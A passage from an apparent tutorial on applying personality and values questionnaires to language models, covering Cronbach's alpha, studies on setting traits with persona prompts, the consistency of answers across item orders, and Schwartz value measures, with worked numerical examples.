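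The tester then scores the answers. Suppose a four-item extraversion scale consists of "I am talkative", "I enjoy parties", "I am quiet" and "I avoid crowds". The last two are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less extraversion. The tester subtracts each reverse-keyed rating from 6, then averages all four. If a model answers 5, 5, 2 and 2, the adjusted ratings are 5, 5, 4 and 4, and the score is 4.5. Without the reversal, the score would be 3.5.

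The rating scale can also run backwards. In one of Rajput and colleagues' prompts, 1 meant "very much like me" and 5 meant "not like me at all". A tester has to reverse all the ratings from that prompt before comparing them with ratings from a prompt that uses the usual order.

### Cronbach's alpha

A trait score is easier to trust if the items agree with one another. The usual measure of this agreement is Cronbach's alpha:

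α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₓ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σₓ² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. When respondents who rate one item high tend to rate the others high, and likewise for low ratings, σₓ² is much larger than the sum of the item variances. If the items are unrelated, the two are equal and alpha is 0.

The table shows invented ratings by one model under four prompts that describe different people. The prompts play the part of respondents.

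| Prompt | "I am talkative" | "I enjoy parties" | "I am quiet" (reverse-keyed) | "I avoid crowds" (reverse-keyed) | Score after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |

The variances of the four items are 1.25, 2, 1 and 1.25, which add up to 5.5. The totals after reversing are 6, 10, 14 and 18, with a variance of 20. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 5.5/20), or 0.97.

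If the tester forgets to reverse the last two items, the totals become 12, 14, 12 and 14, with a variance of only 1, and alpha drops to −6. A negative alpha can come from a scoring mistake like this one or from a model that tends to give opposite statements the same rating.

Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items correlate no more strongly with each other. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If r is only 0.1, alpha is 0.50 for a nine-item scale and 0.87 for a 60-item scale. A high alpha on the IPIP-NEO is therefore weaker evidence that the items correlate strongly than the same alpha on the BFI, which has about nine items per trait.

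The formula also requires respondents whose answers differ. If a model gives the same ratings every time, all the variances are zero and alpha is undefined. Psychologists get variation by testing many people, but someone testing a single model has to create it, and their method affects what alpha means.

### Eighteen models under 1,250 prompts

Serapio-García and colleagues created the variation with short biographies. One described somebody who gardens, takes photographs, travels and bakes pies. Each prompt told the model to respond in a way that matched the biography, then asked it to rate a single item. They combined 50 biographies with five phrases for introducing the item and five wordings of the rating scale, for 1,250 versions of each item. Across the two inventories and 75 items from other tests, each model gave 523,750 ratings.

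They tested 18 models, six base and 12 instruction-tuned. The newest was GPT-4o. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

For reliability, they required alpha and two related measures, Guttman's λ₆ and McDonald's ω, to be at least 0.70 on every trait. Guttman's λ₆ depends on how well the other items predict each item, and McDonald's ω depends on how far the items reflect a single underlying factor. Requiring all three proved useful because the base model PaLM 62B had an ω of almost 1 on every trait but an alpha of −0.55 for conscientiousness.

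They checked construct validity in three ways. A trait's IPIP-NEO score should correlate with its BFI score (convergent validity), and they required an average correlation of at least 0.60. It should correlate much less with the BFI scores for other traits (discriminant validity), and they required an average gap of at least 0.40. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.90 for the same trait and 0.42 for different traits, a gap of 0.48. The third check, criterion validity, was whether the scores correlated with tests of related qualities as they do in people. For example, an agreeable character should score low on aggression.

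The table shows the results for the 12 instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Lowest alpha on any trait | Correlation between inventories, same trait | Gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
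| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Eleven of the 12 models pass on reliability, but only seven reach a gap of 0.40. Two of those seven, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, are doubtful because the preprint elsewhere gives their gaps as 0.39 and 0.38. GPT-3.5 Turbo passes on reliability but not on the gap. Its scores for different traits correlated at 0.55 on average, so the questionnaire didn't separate the traits well.

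All six base models failed. Their scores for the same trait on the two inventories barely correlated (−0.01 to 0.05), and most of their alphas were close to zero.

On the third check, instruction-tuned models generally did better, and larger models also did better, but less consistently. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. However, Llama 2-Chat 7B did better than the larger Llama 2-Chat models on the correlation between conscientiousness and valuing achievement.

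These statistics describe how a model's answers vary between characters. A high alpha means that when a biography raises the score on one extraversion item, it tends to raise the scores on the others too. A high alpha doesn't show that the model has a stable level of extraversion of its own, and the experiment didn't test the models without a biography. The results support the claim that large instruction-tuned models can answer as coherent characters.

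The 1,250 prompts use 50 biographies 25 times each, so they aren't independent characters either. Serapio-García and colleagues cited this repetition as one reason they didn't rely on factor analysis. If the biographies cause most of the variation, the effective sample size is closer to 50. A correlation of 0.90 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.94, which is still high. The differences in the last column would be much less certain, and one as small as 0.38 versus 0.43 would mean little.

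### Setting a trait with adjectives

The second part of the study tested whether an instruction could set a trait to a chosen level. Serapio-García and colleagues started from a published list of adjective pairs that describe opposite ends of the Big Five traits, such as silent and talkative. They extended the list to 104 adjectives and added qualifiers to make nine levels for each trait. At level 1 for extraversion, the prompt describes the character as extremely introverted, extremely silent and so on. Level 4 uses "a bit introverted", level 5 "neither introverted nor extraverted", and level 9 "extremely extraverted".

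In the first experiment, each prompt set the level of only one trait. Combining five traits, nine levels and the same 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts, and each of the 12 instruction-tuned models answered the IPIP-NEO under every prompt. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the requested level and the score. This correlation is 1 if a higher requested level always gives a higher score, and it averaged at least 0.80 for every model except Llama 2-Chat 7B.

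Scores can have a high rank correlation without moving far. Flan-PaLM 8B's rank correlation for openness was 0.93, but its median score rose only from 2.34 at the lowest level to 3.88 at the highest. Flan-PaLM 540B's median rose from 1.30 to 4.78 between the same levels. Averaged over the five traits, Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4, and Mistral 7B Instruct's by 0.78.

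In Flan-PaLMChilla 62B, the model whose full results the study plots, traits that the prompt didn't mention stayed fairly steady. Openness remained near 3 while the prompts changed other traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most. A tester who wants to change one trait should score all five, because an instruction to be more agreeable may also make the character less anxious.

The second experiment set all five traits at once, each to extremely low or extremely high, which gives 32 combinations. The instructions gave less control over every model's scores than when they set one trait at a time. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score moved only from 2.88 to 3.52, compared with 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was set alone. Flan-PaLM 540B's and GPT-4o's scores still moved by at least 2.5 points on average for each trait.

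The effects are large, but the test is partly circular. The researchers matched their adjectives to the facets that the IPIP-NEO measures, so a prompt containing "talkative" comes before items about talking to people. A model can score well by recognising that the words in the instruction and the item mean similar things. The result is therefore good evidence that the model followed the instruction, but weaker evidence of a character that would also appear in other tasks.

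*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) also uses adjectives to control how strongly a model shows a trait, but its inventory has 16 traits instead of five. A finer inventory gives the tester more traits to adjust and more unintended changes to check for.

### From ratings to social-media posts

When a model's scores on two questionnaires agree, this may only show that it answers questionnaires consistently. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore had the largest model from each family write social-media posts, up to 1.125 million of them, under the same 2,250 persona prompts. They then rated the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool that estimates personality from text.

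The questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The posts also followed the requested trait levels, with average rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 depending on the model. The weakest correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B. When that model played someone extremely neurotic, common words in its posts included "hate", "depressed" and "nervous". When it played the opposite character, they included "happy" and "relaxing".

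This is better evidence than another questionnaire because it shows that the personas changed the posts as well as the ratings. But the comparison with people is misleading, because the persona prompts pushed characters to both ends of each scale, while most people are somewhere in the middle. A wider spread of scores raises a correlation even when the underlying relationship is no stronger. If the models' scores were spread 2.2 times as widely as people's, with the same scatter around the trend, a correlation of 0.38 would become 0.67.

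The same instruction also caused both the ratings and the posts. Telling a model to be extremely outgoing or extremely shy would shift its questionnaire score and its writing in the same direction, so the two would correlate even if its usual writing had nothing to do with its usual score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a questionnaire given without a persona predicts how the model will write. Serapio-García nevertheless said, in St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, that the method lets a tester check how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour. To do that, the tester would have to compare scores and behaviour under the prompts the model gets in actual use.

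### A clinical inventory

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), which clinicians use to assess personality and mental disorders. It has 567 true-or-false statements, and the purpose of many is hard to guess. The researchers used 15 scales on matters such as anxiety, anger and low self-esteem, as well as scales that detect careless or evasive answers.

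Each persona combined one of 100 everyday biographies with a sentence about a trait at one of three strengths (opposite, weak or strong). For the depression scale, the opposite version was "I am a positive person", the weak version described a passive attitude, and the strong version described a bleak view of one's own prospects and abilities. With 15 scales, each model answered as 4,500 characters, plus the 100 biographies without a trait sentence.

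In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 families, the strong sentences raised the score on the intended scale in 98% to 100% of cases, and the opposite sentences lowered it in 95% to 97%. Smaller models were about two percentage points less accurate, and base models about four. Alpha was around 0.8 for most models tested.

Base models did far better in MindShift than in the work of Serapio-García and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the prompt's layout. MindShift's prompt is a first-person text that stops just before "true" or "false", so a base model only has to continue it. Sentences about a trait also give the model much more information about a character than a love of baking does. Testers who get incoherent answers from a base model should try this kind of layout before concluding that the model can't play a character.

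The inventory's scales for careless answers include a check for indiscriminate agreement. It flagged Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" 96% of the time, so Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded the model. The BFI and the IPIP-NEO have no such built-in check.

MindShift scores need careful reading, because they compare models with other models. The researchers converted each raw score x with the formula

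T = 50 + 10 × (x − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the answers of 41 language models. A depression score of 60 therefore means one standard deviation above the average for language models playing these characters. It has no clinical meaning, and Vasiliuk and colleagues say that they don't intend to diagnose anything.

They also report that models with higher defensiveness scores wrote longer answers to multiple-choice questions, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81 on two tests. The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on only about 11 models. With 18 scales to choose from, a few strong correlations could arise by chance, so the link needs to be confirmed on a new set of models.

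### Writing samples and examples in place of instructions

All these instructions name the trait or come close to naming it. A tester could instead show the model how a person with the trait writes or answers, and let it infer the rest. Bigelow and colleagues did this with answered statements, each of which showed directly whether the character would agree. Ordinary writing contains much less of this direct evidence.

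Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 2,467 personal essays whose writers had been classed as high or low on each of the Big Five traits. This part of the method isn't in-context learning. At test time, each model first wrote an essay in character and then answered the IPIP-NEO with that essay in its context. The instructions told the model to answer as if it were "positive in openness", and so on for each trait.

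A profile counted as matched only if all five traits came out on the intended side, high or low. No model matched more than three of the 32 possible profiles, or 9.4%. Random guessing would match one on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. Gemma 7B matched three before fine-tuning and two or fewer afterwards.

Scoring each trait separately can make the same performance look much better than requiring all five to be right. If a model gets each trait right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 33% of the time. At 60% per trait, that falls to 8%. The appropriate measure depends on the use. Somebody who only wants a more talkative assistant can check extraversion, but a researcher simulating particular people needs the whole profile.

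Fine-tuning made the answers roughly 15% to 33% less variable. For GPT-3.5, the variance fell from 1.80 to 1.23 under one wording of the questionnaire. Rajput and colleagues interpret this as better reliability. But they calculated the variance over all 32 target profiles, so it may have fallen partly because the model distinguished less between characters. A model that gave every character the same ratings would look perfectly stable on this measure, even if it matched almost no profiles.

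One of the essays shows why writing samples are hard to use. A student calls a night out "a blast" and wants to have fun, but also complains that they can't leave home without their family asking questions. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classified the writer as extraverted, but the label was introverted. It got the other four traits right. The essay describes both the writer's wishes and their living arrangements, and either could be the stronger evidence about extraversion.

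Rajput and colleagues suggest collecting writing about specific situations that bring out a trait. Their own attempt failed, but it used small or old models and mixed writing samples with fine-tuning and trait labels, so samples might still work in a prompt. A fairer comparison would convey the same target character to one model in four ways, each in a separate run: adjectives, a writing sample, a sample dialogue and a set of answered questionnaire items. The answered items would have to include reverse-keyed ones, or the model could succeed by copying a number.

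### What changes the scores when nobody intends it

Testers assign personas to change a model's scores, but scores can also change while the persona stays the same. Tosato and colleagues measured by how much in work presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They used their test framework, PERSIST, to collect more than 2 million responses. They report 25 open models in the abstract, but their full list has 29 models, including two Claude models used only in the reasoning tests.

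The models answered the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers presented the items one at a time, keeping earlier items and answers in the context. They repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders, with settings that minimised random variation between runs.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even in models with over 400 billion weights, the ratings of a single item had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Part of the gain in consistency may come from larger models giving more extreme ratings, which have less room to vary because a rating of 5 can't go higher.

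The effect of order on a trait score depends on whether the items shift together. If the errors on nine items are independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per item becomes 0.3/√9, or 0.1, in the average. If an order makes the model rate all nine items higher, averaging does not remove the shift. A tester should therefore compute the spread of the trait score itself over several orders.

These findings may be consistent with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues reported, because the two studies compare different things. A questionnaire can distinguish assigned characters well even if it distinguishes models' default personalities badly. Suppose that reordering the items changes a trait score with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the persona prompts produce characters whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, differences between the characters account for 0.64/(0.64 +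 0.04), or 94%, of the variance. If the tester instead compares the default scores of several models, and these have a standard deviation of only 0.2, differences between the models account for 50%.

Paraphrasing the items as well as reordering them increased the variation for models with more than 50 billion parameters, but there were only four of these. It made no significant difference for the 19 smaller models.

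Keeping earlier questions and answers in the context, instead of asking each item in a fresh one, made the four large models more consistent and the small ones much less consistent. The history may work like a set of demonstrations. A large model can infer a character from its earlier ratings and continue it, while a small one may copy recent numbers, which would make its answers depend on whatever came just before. Tosato and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

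Reasoning before answering made most models' answers vary more. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, the variation grew with the amount of reasoning. The models also gave higher probabilities to the ratings they chose, at least in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. Different runs can produce different justifications, and each can make its own rating look almost certain, so high confidence in one answer is poor evidence that the next run will give the same one. The models' words were sampled at random for this comparison, so some of the extra variation may come from the many extra words in the reasoning.

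One possible cause of the instability is that the items were written for people. An AI system has little reason to give any particular answer when asked whether it "is depressed, blue". Tosato and colleagues rewrote such items to suit language models, changing that one to "focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the rewritten questionnaires varied about as much as answers to the originals.

Some personas changed how much the answers varied as well as their average. Models playing a Buddhist monk answered more consistently than the default assistant, while models playing somebody with schizophrenia answered less consistently. The researchers suggest that inconsistency might be a sign of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers don't want. Their results only weakly support this, because a model told to play somebody with disorganised thinking may be following the instruction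 when it answers inconsistently.

Tosato and colleagues show that a score from one run, with the items in one order, is too uncertain for comparing models whose scores are close. They also conclude that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour. Their data aren't enough to support this, because they measured questionnaire answers, not behaviour in other tasks, and they didn't have people answer the same items in 250 orders.

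### Socially desirable answers

People often describe themselves as kinder, calmer and harder-working than they are, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. Language models' scores show a similar bias. In tests by Serapio-García and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 2 and Mixtral models scored higher on the four traits people tend to admire and lower on neuroticism. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its median agreeableness on the BFI rose from 3.33 to 3.89, and its neuroticism fell from 2.75 to 2.38.

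Tosato and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. As models got larger, the default assistant's scores rose on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and fell on neuroticism and all three dark traits. Some scores were outside the typical human range.

A flattering score may be accurate. Developers train assistants to be polite, patient and thorough, so a high rating for agreeableness may correctly describe the default character. Bias is more likely if the rating depends on how obvious the test is. Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models gave more socially desirable answers as they saw more questionnaire items. Twenty items in a row are easier to recognize as a personality test than a single item about parties, which could come up in any conversation.

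PERSIST doesn't show whether this holds in newer models. It compared answers with and without earlier items in the context, but reported how much the ratings varied, not whether they became more flattering. The pattern with model size doesn't settle the question either, because a larger model could score higher regardless of the number of items.

A tester can check whether the number of items shown at once affects a current model's scores by presenting the same items in blocks of one, five and 20, with the order shuffled, and comparing the average trait scores. If agreeableness is 4.2 in all three conditions, block size has no visible effect. If it rises from 3.8 to 4.4 as the blocks get larger, the score depends on block size, and the tester should report the two together. Each block should contain the same proportion of reverse-keyed items. Otherwise, a growing tendency to agree with every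 item could be mistaken for a growing tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

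## Shifting stated values with a persona

Personality questionnaires cover what someone is like, and values questionnaires cover what is important to them. A persona instruction can change the answers to either, but the published results on values seem to conflict. Some researchers find that personas rearrange a model's priorities, while others find that personas barely change them.

### Schwartz's ten values

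Most of this research uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which he summarises in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021). The theory treats values as goals that help people meet three universal needs: staying alive, coordinating with others and keeping the group going. The original version has ten values in four groups.

| Group | Values | Sample description from a questionnaire |
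|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | "He strongly believes that people should care for nature." |
| Conservation | conformity, tradition, security | "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | "Getting ahead in life is important to him." |
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | "It is important to her to have a good time." |

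The values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible, while values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, conflict. People's other characteristics tend to relate to the values in order around the circle. For example, religious people usually score higher on tradition and lower on hedonism than less religious people, and the difference changes gradually across the values between those two. A tester can therefore check a religious persona's scores on all the values, not only on tradition.

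In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One version has 40 items for the ten values. The revised version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of 19 narrower values. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

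Cronbach's alpha averages 0.72 for the 19 values. This is lower than the figures for personality inventories, but each value is measured with only three items, and alpha rises with the number of items.

### Centring the scores

Some respondents rate nearly every description a 5 or 6, while others stay between 2 and 4. Value researchers usually correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a respondent's average rating over all items from each of their value scores. The centred scores show how important each value is to a respondent relative to their other values. Schwartz prefers these relative priorities because people's behaviour depends on how they trade off one value against another.

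The table shows invented scores for three characters on four values, each measured with the same number of items.

| Character | Benevolence | Tradition | Achievement | Power | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| A, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B, raw | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B, centred | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| C, raw | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C, centred | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

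A's centred score for benevolence is 6 − 5 = +1. A and B differ by two points on every raw score but have the same priorities. A and C have the same raw score for tradition, but only C puts tradition first.

Centring can change a value's centred score even when the model's ratings for that value stay the same. Suppose a persona instruction raises B's tradition score from 3 to 5 and changes nothing else. B's mean rises to 3.5, so the centred scores for benevolence, achievement and power all fall by half a point. A tester who looks only at centred scores might wrongly report that the persona made the model less benevolent.

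Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, also argue that the mean rating can be informative, since somebody who rates every value highly may be more guided by values in general. Centring can also change a study's conclusions. In a meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between valuing power and being agreeable was −0.57 in studies with centred ratings and −0.25 in studies with raw ones. For a language model, a high mean may reflect only a tendency to agree with any description. Reporting the mean rating alongside the centred scores is safest.

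### Rank-order and ipsative stability

Someone who gives a model a persona usually wants its values to change with the persona but stay the same when only the topic of conversation changes. A saint and a tyrant have different priorities, but a chat about chess should not make either of them care more about tradition.

To test this, researchers have adapted two measures of stability from psychology. Rank-order stability compares personas with one another. The tester ranks them by their score on one value after each of two conversations, then correlates the two rankings. Ipsative stability compares the values within a single persona. The tester ranks that persona's values from most to least important in each conversation, then correlates those rankings.

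A model can score perfectly on one measure and very poorly on the other. The table shows invented centred scores for three personas after two conversations.

| Persona | Grammar: benevolence, tradition, power | Joke: benevolence, tradition, power |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1.2, −0.2, −1.0 | 0.7, 0.1, −0.8 |
| Judge | 0.9, 0.0, −0.9 | 0.8, 0.0, −0.8 |
| Soldier | 0.6, 0.2, −0.8 | 1.0, −0.1, −0.9 |

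All three personas put benevolence first and power last both times, so their ipsative stability is 1. But the nurse has the highest benevolence score of the three after the grammar conversation and the lowest after the joke, while the soldier goes from lowest to highest, so the rank-order stability of benevolence is −1. This pattern would be expected if the model gave every persona nearly the same profile with a little noise.

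Centring does not affect ipsative stability, because subtracting one number from all of a respondent's scores leaves their order unchanged. It can change rank-order stability, because each persona has its own mean and so has a different number subtracted. Neither measure shows how far apart the personas are. If their scores differ by only 0.01 but always fall in the same order, rank-order stability is still 1.

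### Changing only the topic of conversation

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, used both measures on 21 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. They told the models to play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's books, such as Gandalf, or 50 famous people, such as Marilyn Monroe. A second copy of the model played a user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the researchers asked the model to rate one item from the 40-item PVQ. They presented each item separately after the same conversation, so no rating could influence another.

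Mixtral 8x7B Instruct had the highest rank-order stability, at 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the famous people. Qwen 72B reached 0.24 and 0.46. The Llama 2 and Phi models were much less stable. Two long-term studies of people, which the researchers cite for comparison, found rank-order stability of 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. People therefore kept their relative order better over several years than the personas did when the topic changed.

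The models' values were more stable without a persona. Mixtral's ipsative stability was 0.84 and Qwen 72B's was 0.73, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 in the two studies of people. Kovač and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the models' values as stable as a person's, since a chat about chess is a much smaller disturbance than eight years of adult life.

Changing the topic may not cause all the instability. Kovač and colleagues averaged over pairs of different topics, but two conversations on the same topic would also differ by chance. A tester can measure this chance variation by running each topic twice. If two joke conversations agree at 0.6, and a joke and a chess conversation agree at 0.4, the change of topic accounts only for the drop from 0.6 to 0.4.

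Longer conversations weakened the personas. As the number of messages grew from 3 to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but its ipsative stability hardly changed. The characters' profiles moved towards the one Mixtral gives with no persona and no conversation. A questionnaire given immediately after the persona instruction can therefore overstate how distinct the characters will be 40 messages later.

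### Giving a model a value to hold

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, asked whether a model's values fit together as people's do. They gave the PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with all 57 items in one prompt. They compared five prompts, running each 300 times per model at each of two randomness settings.

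For each set of 300 runs, the researchers calculated the correlation between the scores for each pair of values, then drew a map that places values close together if their scores rise and fall together. In people, this map is roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. The researchers rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then added up the squared distances that remained. The table shows the range of these totals across all models and settings. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

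| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | a title and a surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | an age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Generated persona | two or three sentences that the model wrote | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | a value to hold, such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 |

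The value anchor gave or tied for the closest match in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and setting. It also worked when the researchers asked the Llama models the questions one after another, with distances of 0.14 to 0.18.

Naming one value also changed the scores for the others. The anchored value had the highest average score, its neighbours on the circle scored almost as high, and the values opposite it scored lowest. Since these other values weren't in the prompt, the model was reproducing the way values go together in people. It wasn't only matching words in the anchor with words in the items, as it could in the personality experiments that used adjectives.

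Rozen and colleagues conclude from the answers to the basic prompt that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. Models sometimes gave inconsistent answers to different items about the same value, which is strong evidence for this conclusion. The distances in the table are weaker evidence, because correlations between values describe differences among people, and the basic prompt doesn't specify a person. If one person with firm priorities filled in the questionnaire 300 times, the answers would hardly vary, and a map drawn from the few random differences wouldn't resemble a circle.

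Average priorities can resemble those of humans without such variation, and most did. In many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the 19 values had a correlation above 0.8 with the human ranking. Caring for people close to oneself was usually near the top and dominating others near the bottom. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception, with a very low correlation.

### Two hundred random people

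Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about personas. For each questionnaire, they generated 200 random personas with an age, sex, income, country, religion, education and occupation. Seven models, including Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, answered as these people. On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same option out of six.

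Besides the PVQ-RR, the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers five areas of moral concern. For each area, Lee and colleagues calculated an inertia index,

I = 1 − H/log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers, the measure of spread introduced earlier for the order of examples. The index is 1 if every persona gets the same answer and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all six options. An even split between two options gives 0.61. The researchers also measured how much the distribution of answers differed from the no-persona baseline, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The figures are averages over the seven models.

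| Moral concern | Inertia index | Difference from baseline | Answers in the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

Answers about harm and fairness varied the least in all seven models, but a difference of 0.29 from the baseline isn't negligible. Suppose a model always answers 6 without a persona, and with personas it answers 6 in 55% of cases and 5 in the other 45%. The divergence, with logarithms to base 2, is about 0.27. It would be the same if those 45% had moved to 1, because the measure ignores the order of the options. The average change in rating points is 0.45 in the first case and 2.25 in the second, so it is worth reporting too.

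Lee and colleagues gave personas to three models and found that the effect on PVQ-RR scores depended on which detail of the persona changed and which value was scored. The average tradition score was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christians. Religion's effect was 1.42 standard deviations on tradition but only 0.32 on universalism. A persona's sex made almost no difference to any value. The researchers acknowledge that the models may be repeating a stereotype of Orthodox believers. Only a comparison with real believers' answers could show whether the size of the difference is right.

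Some of their other evidence for inertia is weaker than it looks. They drew three separate sets of 200 personas and found that each model's average scores correlated at about 0.99 or higher between sets, which they take to show that the bias lies in the models. But averages over 200 personas would be about this stable even if personas strongly affected the scores. If personas changed an item's rating with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average over 200 of them would have a standard error of only 0.08. If item averages differed by about a point, two such sets would still correlate at 0.99.

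Lee and colleagues also repeated the moral questionnaire in a shuffled order with 60 personas. The centred score for harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, authority's rose from −0.54 to −0.08, and purity replaced harm as the highest score. They report a correlation of 0.77 between the two orders and call the moral orientation stable, but the five centred scores they print correlate at only about 0.49.

### Why personas matter in one design and not in another

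The three studies used very different personas. A value anchor almost states the answer to some of the items. "Gandalf" refers to a character whose opinions appear across several books. A divorced farm manager with a high income could hold almost any view about suffering, so that description provides little basis for changing a model's answer.

A persona's effect also depends on how the model would answer without it. In the Bayesian account of prompts, a persona multiplies the odds of an answer. Suppose a persona makes disagreement four times as likely relative to agreement. If a model starts with even odds on a statement about tradition, its probability of disagreeing rises from 50% to 80%. If it starts at 1 to 99 on a statement about cruelty to animals, the same persona raises the probability from 1% to only about 4%. Developers train assistants to avoid harm and treat people fairly, which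 may be why the starting odds on these subjects are so uneven. Many people of any age or income would also strongly agree that cruelty is wrong, so it may be partly realistic that personas change these answers so little.

A persona that directly describes unkindness can overcome this starting point, as Fitz and colleagues showed with an instruction to be low in agreeableness. Lee and colleagues tested short demographic descriptions but no cruel characters, so their results don't show that a model's answers about harm are fixed.

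The measures differ too. Rozen and colleagues looked at which values rise and fall together, a pattern that a persona can affect without changing the overall ranking. Lee and colleagues looked at how concentrated the answers were. They cite *Stick to your Role!* as evidence that models' values stay stable across prompts, but that study found high ipsative stability in only some of the models, and rank-order stability below the human level in all of them. The persona results agree on one point: answers tend to return to the model's default profile when the persona is vague or far back in the conversation.

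A tester can find out which explanation applies to a model by giving it the same questionnaire with three kinds of persona: demographic descriptions, well-known characters and value anchors. For each kind, the tester should report the average change from the no-persona baseline in rating points, the spread between personas, and both kinds of stability. If value anchors change the answers and demographic descriptions don't, the model can express other values but doesn't infer them from a person's background.

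### Cultural differences between models

Researchers also use values questionnaires to study which culture a model resembles. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ without personas to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. All three rated benevolence and universalism highly. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the other two did, even after Segerer adjusted for its lower ratings overall. Segerer links this to collectivist cultures' emphasis on the group over the individual.

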